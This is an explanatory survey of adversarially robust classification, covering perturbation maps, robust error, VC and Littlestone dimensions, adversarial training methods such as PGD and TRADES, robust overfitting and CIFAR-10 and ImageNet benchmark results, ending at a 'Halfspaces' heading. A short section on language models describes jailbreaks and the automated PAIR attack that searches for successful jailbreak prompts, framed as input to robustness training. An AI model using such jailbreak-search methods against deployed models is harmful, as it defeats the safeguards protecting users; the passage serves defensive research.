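# Learning classifiers that withstand adversarial perturbations: sample sizes and reductions from online learning

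## The robust learning problem and its measures of complexity

Adversarially robust learning concerns classifiers that must label inputs correctly even when someone deliberately alters them. A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to every input, such as "abnormal" or "normal" to a medical scan, and a learning algorithm builds one from labelled examples. Researchers usually test a classifier by measuring its error rate on new examples from the same source, but one that does well on this test can still fail badly on inputs that an opponent has picked.

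The standard example comes from image recognition. An attacker takes a photograph that a classifier labels correctly and shifts every pixel value by an amount too small for a person to notice, choosing the direction of each shift to push the classifier towards a mistake. The classifier then gives the altered photograph a different label. Szegedy and colleagues reported this for neural networks in 2013 and coined the term "adversarial example". Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, note that Biggio and colleagues observed the same thing independently, and that researchers on spam filtering had studied such attacks much earlier. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, gives an example of a physical alteration, in which small stickers on traffic signs fool self-driving cars.

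### Perturbation maps and robust error

A perturbation map U assigns to each input x a set U(x) of inputs that the adversary may present in its place. For an image made of p numbers, a common choice is

U(x) = { z : |z_i − x_i| ≤ r for every i from 1 to p },

so that each value may move by at most the radius r. Even a small radius leaves an enormous set. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has p = 3,072 values, and if each is a whole number that may move by up to 8 in either direction, U(x) holds about 10^3,780 images. The map need not be a ball of this kind. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, whose definitions later work on sample sizes has largely kept, require only that U(x) contain at least one input.

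Let D be the unknown distribution that produces examples (x, y), where x is an input and y its label, 0 or 1. The robust error of a classifier h is

R_U(h) = Pr over (x, y) from D [ h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x) ].

An example x counts as an error if the classifier h misclassifies any perturbation z in U(x), the set of perturbations available to the adversary. The adversary chooses z after the learner has fixed h, so the robust error is the average over examples of the worst case over perturbations. If U(x) contains only x, the robust error is the ordinary error rate.

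An example much smaller than an image can be worked out entirely by hand. Let the inputs be the whole numbers from 1 to 1,024. The learner competes with the best classifier in the hypothesis class H, which here consists of 1,024 thresholds. The threshold h_t labels an input 1 if it is at least t and 0 otherwise. The adversary may move an input by up to r = 16 steps in either direction.

Suppose all 1,024 inputs are equally likely and h_513 gives the correct labels. Its ordinary error is zero, but the adversary can push any input from 497 to 512 up across the threshold and any from 513 to 528 down across it, so its robust error is 32/1,024, or about 3.1%. No classifier of any kind has a lower robust error on these data. Each input x from 481 to 512 has label 0 and can be paired with the input x + 32, which has label 1. The adversary can move both to the point x + 16, and whatever label a classifier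 gives that point is wrong for one of them. These 32 pairs share no inputs, so every classifier makes robust errors on at least 32 inputs.

### What the learner must achieve, and against whom

The learner receives m uncorrupted training examples, drawn independently from D. In the basic model it also knows the map U, but not which perturbation the adversary will choose. The adversary perturbs only the inputs that the trained classifier must label at test time, which security researchers call an evasion attack. Poisoning, where the adversary corrupts the training data, is a different problem with its own theory, and a guarantee against evasion does not protect against it. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, traces work on poisoning back to the malicious-noise and nasty-noise models of learning.

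The goal is a robust version of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner may have excess error up to ε, and it may miss this target with probability up to δ because of an unlucky sample. In the realizable setting, some member of H has zero robust error, and the learner must reach robust error at most ε. The agnostic setting drops this assumption, and the learner must come within ε of the smallest robust error in H. The sample complexity m(ε, δ) is the smallest number of examples with which some learning algorithm meets the requirement with probability at least 1 − δ on every distribution that the setting allows. If no finite number suffices, H is not robustly learnable for that U.

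The threshold example with equally likely inputs belongs to the agnostic setting, where the learner has to reach a robust error of 3.1% plus ε. Removing the inputs from 497 to 528 from the distribution makes the example realizable, because it leaves a gap around the boundary and the threshold h_513 then has zero robust error. If inputs 496 and 529 both still occur, h_513 is the only member of H with zero robust error, although all 33 thresholds from 497 to 529 have zero ordinary error. Realizability is therefore a much stronger assumption in the robust sense than in the ordinary sense, because the data must lie away from the boundary as well as fit a member of H.

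### Which label should a perturbed input receive?

The robust error above holds the classifier to the label of the original input at every perturbation. Gourdeau and colleagues call this "constant in the ball". They contrast it with an "exact in the ball" definition, under which each perturbed input must receive its own true label. If c is the target, meaning the rule that gives the true label of every input, the exact version is

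Pr over x from D [ h(z) ≠ c(z) for some z in U(x) ].

In the threshold example, the exact definition penalises a misplaced boundary, while the constant definition penalises a boundary where the data are dense, even if it is in the right place. When all inputs are equally likely and h_513 is the target, h_513 has zero error under the exact definition. The neighbouring threshold h_512 disagrees with the target at a single point, but 33 inputs lie within 16 steps of that point, so an ordinary error of 0.1% becomes an exact robust error of 3.2%. Under the constant definition, every threshold from 497 to 529, including h_512 and h_513, has an error of 3.1%.

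This can give the correct classifier a high error under the constant-in-the-ball definition. A parity function labels a string of bits by whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd. Flipping one of those bits changes the label, so Gourdeau and colleagues find that the correct parity function has a constant-in-the-ball error of 1, the worst possible value, once the adversary may flip one bit. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) explains that when the radius covers the whole input space, the best classifier under the constant-in-the-ball definition gives every input the same label, while the best under the exact definition is still the target. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) adopts the exact definition because its learning problems place considerable probability near the decision boundary.

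The exact definition has drawbacks. Measuring the error requires true labels for perturbed inputs that nobody has labelled, and the definition is meaningless without a target function, which rules out the agnostic setting. It can also make trivial problems unlearnable. Gourdeau and colleagues take two classifiers on bit strings, one that copies the first bit and one that copies the second, and a distribution on which those two bits always agree. An ordinary learner could return either classifier and never make a mistake on this distribution, but it cannot tell from any number of examples which one is the target. An adversary who flips one of the two bits can move every input to a point where the classifiers disagree. Whatever the learner outputs, its exact robust errors against the two possible targets therefore add up to at least 1, so against one of them the error is at least one half.

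If the target c is constant on U(x) for every x that the data can produce, then c(z) equals c(x) for every z in U(x), and the two definitions coincide. Invisible changes to a photograph plausibly meet this condition, since the object in the picture stays the same. The condition fails for a measurement close to a cut-off, where a small change can alter the correct label. The general theorems on sample size use the constant version, which is what "robust error" means unless otherwise stated.

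### VC dimension, dual VC dimension and the classical sample size

How many examples a learner needs depends on how rich H is. The standard measure of richness is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d. H shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labeling those inputs, some classifier in H produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that H shatters. The number of classifiers in H is a poor measure of richness because infinite classes can be easy to learn.

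Thresholds have d = 1. They shatter the single input 500, since h_400 labels it 1 and h_600 labels it 0. They cannot shatter any two inputs, because no threshold labels the smaller one 1 and the larger one 0.

The dual VC dimension d* swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. Each input x assigns the label h(x) to each classifier h, and d* is the size of the largest set of classifiers that inputs can label in every possible way. Thresholds also have d* = 1. Given two thresholds s < t, no input gets label 0 from h_s and label 1 from h_t, since it would have to lie below s and at or above t. The dual dimension matters for classifiers that combine many others by majority vote, because it limits how many of those one must sample to reproduce the clear majorities at all inputs at once.

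Assouad proved in 1983 that d* is at most 2^(d+1) − 1. For d = 1, a class of three classifiers on eight inputs reaches this limit, with one input for each pattern of labels the three classifiers can give. The inputs label the classifiers in every possible way, so d* = 3, and shattering two inputs would take four classifiers, so d = 1. The same construction with 2^(d+1) − 1 classifiers reaches the limit for every d. Such classes are extreme, and d* can be much closer to d in other classes. For halfspaces, which split the input space with a flat boundary, Montasser gives d* = d, and for feed-forward networks with threshold activations, d* is at most polynomial in d.

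The yardstick for everything that follows is the sample size for ordinary learning, without an adversary. In the realizable setting it is

m = O( (d + log(1/δ)) / ε ),

where O hides a constant factor. Matching lower bounds show that no algorithm can improve on this order. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, credit the upper bound to work by Hanneke in 2016. In the agnostic setting ε² replaces ε. Since the map U(x) = {x} turns robust learning into ordinary learning, no bound that holds for all perturbation maps can fall below these figures, and two preprints of 2026 established that it need not rise above them either.

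For thresholds, a short argument proves the realizable bound directly for the robust error. Suppose h_t has zero robust error, and let the learner return any threshold s that makes no robust error on its m examples. If s is below t, h_s can fail only on negative examples at s − 16 or above, and this set grows as s decreases. Let a be the largest threshold below t at which the set has probability greater than ε. If s is below t and h_s has robust error above ε, then s ≤ a. In that case the sample contains no negative examples at a − 16 or above, because h_s would have failed on them. The probability that m independent draws all miss this set is at most (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm). The case of s above t is symmetric, so the total probability of failure is at most 2e^(−εm). This drops to δ once m reaches ln(2/δ)/ε, regardless of the perturbation radius or the length of the line. With ε = 0.01 and δ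 = 0.05, 369 examples are enough.

### Online learning and the Littlestone dimension

That argument relies on random examples, which an online learner does not need. It receives inputs one at a time, predicts a label for each, then is given the true label and updates. An opponent may choose every input and label in response to the learner's predictions, as long as some member of H agrees with all the labels so far. The learner's mistake bound is the largest number of errors that any such sequence can force. The Littlestone dimension lit(H) is the smallest mistake bound that a deterministic learner can guarantee for H.

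An equivalent definition uses mistake trees. A mistake tree is a complete binary tree with an input at each branching point and one branch for each label, such that for every path from the root to a leaf, some member of H agrees with all the labels on the path. An opponent can use such a tree to force one mistake per level by presenting the input at the root, declaring the learner's prediction wrong, following the branch for the other label, and repeating. Littlestone showed that the optimal mistake bound equals the depth of the deepest such tree.

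The 1,024 thresholds have Littlestone dimension 10. The opponent first presents input 512. Thresholds 1 to 512 label it 1 and thresholds 513 to 1,024 label it 0, so 512 candidates remain whichever label the opponent declares correct. The next input is 256 or 768, which leaves 256 candidates, and after ten rounds and ten mistakes one threshold remains that fits every label. The learner can limit its mistakes to ten by always predicting the label given by most of the remaining candidates, because each mistake then eliminates at least half of them. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, state that, in general, a chain of c thresholds has Littlestone dimension log₂ c, rounded down.

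Thresholds on the real line have infinite Littlestone dimension. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) builds the mistake tree by putting the midpoint of an interval at the root, the midpoints of its two halves on the next level, and so on. Every interval of positive length has a midpoint, so the tree can be arbitrarily deep. The VC dimension is still 1, because the argument about two inputs does not depend on the spacing between them. Real-line thresholds are therefore among the easiest classes to learn from random examples, but no online learner has a finite mistake bound for them.

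In general, the VC dimension of H is at most lit(H), which is at most log₂ of the number of classifiers in H (*Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension*, 2017). Where lit(H) falls between these bounds depends on the structure of H. The table compares thresholds with two other classes on the same 1,024 points: classifiers that give label 1 to a single point, and classifiers that give label 1 to an interval or to nothing.

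| Class | d | d* | lit(H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 thresholds | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1,024 single points | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Intervals | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Thresholds on the real line | 1 | 1 | infinite |

For single points, the learner predicts 0 until its first mistake, which reveals the target. For intervals, the exact formula of Daga and Ramu gives 18, one below the upper bound from counting the classifiers.

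Thresholds are also typical of hard online problems. *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (2018) restates a theorem of Shelah that every class of Littlestone dimension at least k contains about log k thresholds, and that every class containing k thresholds has Littlestone dimension at least about log k. A class with infinite Littlestone dimension therefore contains arbitrarily long chains of thresholds.

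Online learning is relevant to robustness because an attacker chooses perturbations rather than drawing them at random. A learner that trains against an attacker receives a sequence of misclassified inputs, each chosen in response to its current classifier, and mistake bounds apply to such sequences.

### Proper and improper learning

A proper learner must output a member of H, while an improper learner may output any classifier, such as a majority vote of several members. A majority vote of thresholds is always another threshold. For example, the majority of h_100, h_300 and h_700 gives label 1 exactly to inputs from 300 upwards, so it equals h_300. A majority vote of intervals, however, can be a classifier that no single interval matches, since the majority of 1–2, 4–5 and 1–5 gives label 1 to the inputs 1, 2, 4 and 5 but not to 3.

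In ordinary learning, a learner restricted to H can still learn any class of finite VC dimension by empirical risk minimization, which chooses the member of H with the fewest errors on the training examples. But Montasser and colleagues showed that for some classes and perturbation maps, every proper learner fails at robust learning while an improper one succeeds. The direct robust counterpart of empirical risk minimization, robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), chooses the member of H with the fewest robust errors on the training examples. RERM is a proper method, and adversarial training attempts to carry it out in practice.

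## Adversarial training and what it achieves in practice

Adversarial training, which Montasser describes as a heuristic for RERM, is the usual way to make a neural network robust. In symbols, RERM minimizes

(1/m) Σ_i max over z in U(x_i) of 1[ h(z) ≠ y_i ],

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Nobody can compute this minimum for a large network. The error count jumps as the weights change, so it gives no indication of which way to move them, and U(x_i) is far too large to search. Adversarial training replaces the count with a smooth loss and the exhaustive search with a short attack.

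### The min-max objective

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues stated the goal as

min over θ of E over (x, y) from D [ max over z in U(x) of L(θ, z, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L for the loss, normally the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. The attacker solves the inner maximization to find the most damaging perturbation of one input, and the trainer solves the outer minimization to find weights for which even that perturbation does little damage. If the objective is close to zero, almost no input has a perturbation in U(x) that fools the network, whatever method an attacker uses to look for one. In practice, training uses the average over the training examples in place of the average over D.

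### One training step

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), used here to increase the loss. For one training example (x, y) and a box of radius r around x, it runs as follows.

1. Choose a starting point z_0 at random in the box.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point z_t. Move every coordinate by a fixed step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
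3. Project the result back onto the box, which means clipping each coordinate to the range from x_i − r to x_i + r. Steps 2 and 3 together are z_{t+1} = Π( z_t + α · sign(∇_z L(θ, z_t, y)) ), where Π is the projection.
4. After k rounds, update the weights by ordinary gradient descent on the attacked input: θ ← θ − η ∇_θ L(θ, z_k, y), averaged over a batch of examples, with learning rate η.

For the CIFAR-10 images (small colour photographs in ten classes), Mądry and colleagues used r = 8, α = 2 and k = 7 on the pixel scale from 0 to 255. A pixel with value 100 may then range from 92 to 108. If it starts at 105 and the gradient is positive, it moves to 107 and then to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an attack that needs less computation because it takes a single step of size r from x.

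The weight update treats z_k as a fixed input, although z_k depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss with the maximizing input held fixed. Mądry and colleagues point out that the theorem's conditions do not hold for neural networks, since their common building blocks have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. They relied instead on observing that the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

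Most of the compute in adversarial training goes to the attack, because each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the compute for a training iteration with a 10-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary iteration.

### Linear classifiers, where the inner search is exact

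For a linear classifier, a formula gives the inner maximum. Let the labels be −1 and +1, and let the classifier predict the sign of w·x. The margin y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is correct. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w·δ), and if each coordinate of δ may range from −r to r, the most harmful choice is δ_i = −r · y · sign(w_i). Coordinate i then costs r|w_i|, so the worst-case margin is

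y(w·x) − r‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

With w = (3, −2, 1), x = (0.5, −0.2, 0.4) and y = +1, the margin is 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.3 and ‖w‖₁ = 6. If r = 0.3, the adversary moves x to (0.2, 0.1, 0.1) and the margin falls by 1.8, to 0.5, so the prediction is still correct. The adversary can make it wrong once r exceeds 2.3/6, or about 0.38.

With the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−margin)) and a learning rate of 1, an ordinary update changes w to about (3.05, −2.02, 1.04), so every weight grows in magnitude. An update on the attacked input changes w to about (3.08, −1.96, 1.04), so the second weight shrinks. The second measurement is only −0.2, and an adversary with radius 0.3 can reverse its sign, so a robust classifier should rely on it less. In general, an update on an attacked input also pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to r, and it takes a larger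 step because the attacked example is harder to classify.

The formula also explains why tiny changes to an image can do so much harm. Suppose all 3,072 weights of a linear image classifier are +1 or −1, and pixel values range from 0 to 1. With r = 8/255, the adversary lowers the margin by 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96. If each pixel value instead moves up or down by the same amount at random, most of the changes cancel and the margin typically moves by about 1.7. The adversary's coordinated changes have about 55 times the effect of random ones, and this factor is the square root of the number of weights.

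On a linear classifier, one FGSM step achieves the largest possible drop in the margin. PGD with the CIFAR-10 settings achieves 98.4% of that drop on average. Its seven steps of size 2 cover a distance of 14, but the box is 16 wide, so about one coordinate in eight starts too far from the correct edge to reach it. On a network, the gradient's sign can change between steps, and PGD is not guaranteed to come this close to the maximum.

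### Where the approximations enter

The trainer can safely minimize a smooth loss in place of the error count, because the cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is never smaller than the count, so a low loss means few errors. The attacker has no such guarantee, because a perturbation with a higher loss may not cause a misclassification. Suppose the correct label is "cat". Under one perturbation, the network gives probabilities of 0.40 to cat, 0.30 to dog and 0.30 to deer. Under another, it gives 0.45 to cat and 0.55 to dog. An attack that maximizes the loss chooses the first (0.92 against 0.80), but only the second causes a misclassification. This problem doesn't arise with two labels, because the perturbation with the highest loss also has the lowest margin. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, argues for casting adversarial training as a non-zero-sum game, in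 which the attacker's objective is not simply the negative of the trainer's.

PGD may also miss the maximum. The loss it finds is a lower bound on the worst case, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many local maxima that were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that an attack using only gradients would rarely do much better than PGD.

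Later measurements support the conjecture for their own network. Researchers now mostly test with AutoAttack, which *RobustBench* (2020) describes as an ensemble of attacks that need no tuning. Some of these attacks use the network's gradients, and others use only its outputs. Mądry and colleagues reported that their CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy against 20-step PGD, and the RobustBench leaderboard lists it at 44.04% under AutoAttack. Many other defences fared worse. At the end of 2020, four published methods on the leaderboard had clean accuracy of 89% or more but scored below 2% under AutoAttack. A common reason for such failures is that a defence makes the gradients uninformative but leaves the misclassified perturbations in place, so gradient attacks fail only until someone adapts them.

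If the attack used in training is too weak, the network can learn to resist only that attack. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM inputs with a large radius had no resistance to PGD, because the one-step attack produces a restricted set of perturbations that the network can overfit. The problem is milder with a small radius, where the loss is close to linear within the box and FGSM finds nearly the same inputs as PGD. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows that networks trained with newer, better one-step methods can still lose their robustness. On CIFAR-100, the one-step method N-FGSM stayed within about a percentage point of 10-step PGD training at the three smaller radii, but at the largest its accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 0.00%, compared with 4.13% for PGD training.

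The last approximation is in the weights, because RERM returns the best member of H, while gradient descent on a network stops at whatever solution it reaches. For small networks, that solution can be a poor one. When Mądry and colleagues trained a small network against PGD, it gave every input the same label, although ordinary training made the same network accurate. The adversarial loss fell as they repeatedly doubled the network's width. They explain that a straight line may separate two groups of points, but separating the boxes around those points can require a far more complicated curve.

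### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES, the most widely used variant of adversarial training, in 2019. It rests on a way of splitting the robust error. If U(x) contains x itself, then

R_U(h) = Pr[ h(x) ≠ y ] + Pr[ h(x) = y, but h(z) ≠ h(x) for some z in U(x) ].

The first term is the ordinary error. The second is the probability that an input is correctly labelled but lies within the adversary's reach of the decision boundary. In the threshold example with 1,024 equally likely inputs, the correct threshold h_513 has an ordinary error of 0 and a boundary term of 32/1,024. The neighbouring threshold h_512 has an ordinary error of 1/1,024 and a boundary term of 31/1,024, which gives the same total.

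The TRADES loss has one part for each term:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over z in U(x) of KL( f_θ(x) ‖ f_θ(z) ).

Here f_θ(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the labels at x. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists agree and grows as they differ more. The attack searches for the perturbation that most changes the network's output from its output at x, without using the label y. A larger constant β gives more weight to stability and less to accuracy on unaltered inputs. Bartoldson and colleagues use β = 5.

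At the end of 2020, RobustBench listed TRADES at 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack, nine points above the network of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES had lower clean accuracy (the share of unaltered test images labeled correctly), at 84.92% against 87.14%. The comparison slightly favors TRADES because its network used a radius of 7.9/255 instead of 8/255. More of the difference came from when training stopped.

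### The gap between training and test accuracy

The original CIFAR-10 experiment shows how much measured robustness depends on the attack used. Mądry and colleagues trained a residual network, which reaches 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training, against 7-step PGD and then attacked it in several ways.

| Attack on the trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD on an ordinarily trained copy, with the results transferred | 86.0% |
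| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, were much better. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a perturbation radius of 0.3, the network kept 89.3% accuracy against 100-step PGD with 20 restarts per image.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared performance on training and test images. On MNIST the two were close. On CIFAR-10 a wide residual network classified the training images almost perfectly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%, about 50 points lower. Its accuracy on unperturbed test images was about 87%, so it failed mainly on perturbed ones. The attack and the optimization had worked well enough on the training set, but the robustness did not generalize to new images. Schmidt and colleagues suggested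 that CIFAR-10 may be too small for robust training. In support, they proved that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning for certain simple distributions.

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robust test error falls and then rises during adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 it fell to 43.2% shortly after the first learning rate cut, at epoch 100, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, even as the robust training loss kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and observed it on every data set they tried.

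| Data set | Radius | Lowest robust test error | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Late in adversarial training, the network comes closer to minimizing the robust training loss, but its true robust error gets worse. Ordinary training of neural networks rarely behaves like this, and practitioners usually continue it for as long as they can. The increase in robust error is a problem for the view of adversarial training as approximate RERM, since a better approximation would not prevent it. Montasser and colleagues proved that even exact RERM can fail.

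The simplest remedy is early stopping. With it, plain PGD training reached a robust error of 43.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with the published 43.4% for TRADES under the same attack. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%, so the published figure also depended on an early checkpoint. They concluded that early stopping could match nearly all the gains reported for newer algorithms over PGD training. However, they chose the best checkpoint by its error on the test set, which slightly understates the error. A fair procedure holds back some training images for that choice.

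On its own, no other method tested worked as well as early stopping. Smoother learning-rate schedules gave smoother error curves but a higher minimum error, and neither penalties on large weights nor the usual ways of altering or mixing training images beat early stopping. Larger networks also overfitted. Training with additional unlabelled images was a partial exception, with lower robust error than early stopping at some checkpoints, but the error fluctuated widely between checkpoints.

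### Generated training data and scale

A training set that is too small can be enlarged with generated images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, but a generative model can produce millions of similar ones. By 2023 researchers were training on as many as 50 million generated images, and Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack by using a better image generator.

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much further this approach could go. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted the adversarial loss with a formula of the form

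loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images, and A, B, E, a and b are constants that the fit determines. In the versions of the formula that account for image quality, B and E fall as the images improve. The formula gives the best division of a computing budget between a larger network and more data. With good images, the two should grow at about the same rate, and by this standard the network of Wang and colleagues was too large for its data. A network with 79 million weights in place of 267 million, trained with the same amount of computation on more images, reached 71.59%.

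Their best network, a WideResNet-94-16 (94 layers, each 16 times the basic width), trained on 500 million samples and reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. Another, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%. Both clean and robust accuracy were substantially higher than for the network of Mądry and colleagues, which used only the original images. Some of the loss in clean accuracy therefore came from a shortage of data and capacity.

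Because of the constant E, the fitted formula predicts a robust accuracy of only about 90%, even with perfect generated images and unlimited computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors current in 2024. Their best network needed a little over 10^21 operations, so the estimate extrapolates over nearly nine orders of magnitude, and the exact figure deserves little trust. The slow growth in accuracy near the range they measured is better supported.

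They also examined whether the images themselves caused the limit. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network had misclassified. By their criteria, 727 of these no longer showed a recognizable object of the original class. In 39% of the 727, most of the human labellers made the same mistake as the network, such as seeing another animal where the original photograph showed a horse. Excluding all 727 raised the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

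The constant-in-the-ball definition of robust error requires the original label throughout U(x). At a radius of 8/255 on 32 × 32 images, this requirement appears to be wrong for about 7% of the test set, although the estimate comes from a small sample of three labellers from one team. A classifier that labels images as people do would then have a positive robust error, which puts the benchmark in the agnostic setting.

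### Results as of 2026

The leaderboard's top entries have changed little since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench in July 2026 and found none newer than 2024. MeanSparse, a technique that Amini and colleagues apply to a network after training, ranks first on CIFAR-10 with the WideResNet-94-16 architecture. The table gives the main steps on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, with all robust accuracies measured by AutoAttack.

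| Method | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Rice and colleagues (early stopping) | 2020 | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse | 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the best model is MeanSparse with a Swin-L network, which reaches 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy at half the CIFAR-10 radius. On CIFAR-100, which has far fewer training images per class than CIFAR-10, the best model reaches 75.13% and 44.78% at the full radius. Under perturbations meant to be imperceptible, the best CIFAR-10 model therefore still misclassifies about a quarter of test images, the best ImageNet model well over a third, and the best CIFAR-100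 model more than half, including images that each model gets wrong without any attack. These fractions are lower bounds, because a stronger attack than AutoAttack could only find more errors.

Bunzel's main concern is how much clean accuracy robust models lose, which robustness papers rarely state. The best ordinary classifiers score 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, which is 5.9 and 12.2 points above the leading robust models. Part of this gap arises because the best ordinary models use different architectures. Where Bunzel could compare a robust model with an ordinary one of exactly the same architecture, the average gap was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages are rough estimates of the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself, because they include weak and old models as well as the leaders, and the ordinary accuracies come from publications with different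 training recipes.

Research has continued on smaller networks, whose results fall well short of the leaderboard's top. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) lists another method from the same year that has 86.36% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10 and 48.10% accuracy on the hardest test. Such experiments can show that a change helps at a fixed network size, but not whether the gain would hold at the scale of the leading models.

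### Language models

Language models face a different form of attack. Hanneke and Shaeiri mention adversarial prompts and jailbreaks, which lead a model to produce content it has been trained to refuse. The min-max objective still applies in principle if x is a forbidden request and U(x) contains every text that amounts to the same request. The outer step then trains the model to refuse the texts that succeed. The inner step needs a new method, because words are discrete and a small signed step from one word does not usually end at another. No one can write down U(x) either, because a translation or a role-playing story may share no words with the original request. Developers can instead use a second language model to search for successful prompts and add them to the training data. Robey describes one such attack, PAIR, which took 34 seconds on average to find a successful jailbreak. Researchers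 can also perturb the vectors that represent words inside the model. This lets them use gradients and a norm ball again, but robustness within that ball does not guarantee robustness to every rewording. There is no agreed counterpart to the radius r, so a low success rate for one collection of attacks does not limit the success rate of another.

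## When minimizing the robust training error generalizes and when it fails

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can bring the robust training error close to zero while the robust error on test images stays near one half. Uniform convergence, a standard condition in learning theory, rules out such a gap. It holds for robust learning in several important cases, and in those cases minimizing the robust training error (RERM) works. Montasser and colleagues found a class of VC dimension 1 where uniform convergence fails so badly that no proper learner, including RERM, succeeds.

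### Uniform convergence and the robust loss class

Let R̂_U(h) be the robust training error of h, the fraction of the m training examples on which h makes a robust error. For a single classifier chosen in advance, R̂_U(h) is an average of independent draws, so it is likely to be close to R_U(h). With 10,000 examples, the probability that the two differ by more than two percentage points is below 0.07%, by Hoeffding's inequality. RERM, however, uses the sample to choose its classifier, and a large class may contain a classifier that does well on the training examples by luck.

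Uniform convergence excludes such luck. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, R̂_U(h) and R_U(h) differ by at most ε/2 for every h in H at once. Let ĥ be the classifier that RERM returns and h* the member of H with the smallest robust error. Then

R_U(ĥ) ≤ R̂_U(ĥ) + ε/2 ≤ R̂_U(h*) + ε/2 ≤ R_U(h*) + ε.

The outer steps use uniform convergence, and the middle step holds because ĥ minimizes the robust training error over H. The result is the agnostic guarantee.

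How many examples uniform convergence takes depends on the robust loss class. This class contains one function for each h in H, which takes the value 1 on a labelled example (x, y) if h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x), and 0 otherwise. Let v be its VC dimension. The class shatters a set of labelled examples if, for every subset of them, some member of H makes robust errors on that subset and nowhere else in the set. When v is finite, RERM learns H robustly from a sample whose size grows linearly with v:

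m = O( (v + log(1/δ)) / ε² ) in the agnostic setting, and
m = O( (v log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε ) in the realizable setting.

Without an adversary, v equals d. With one, v can be larger or smaller.

For the 1,024 thresholds with r = 16, v is still 1. The threshold h_t makes a robust error on a negative example x if t ≤ x + 16, and on a positive example x if t > x − 16. The class cannot shatter two negative examples, because every threshold that fails on the smaller one also fails on the larger one. It cannot shatter two positive examples either, because every threshold that fails on the larger one also fails on the smaller one. For a negative example x and a positive example x', a threshold that fails on both exists only if x' < x + 32, and a threshold that fails on neither exists only if x' > x + 32. Both conditions cannot hold, so the class cannot shatter this pair either.

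### Halfspaces

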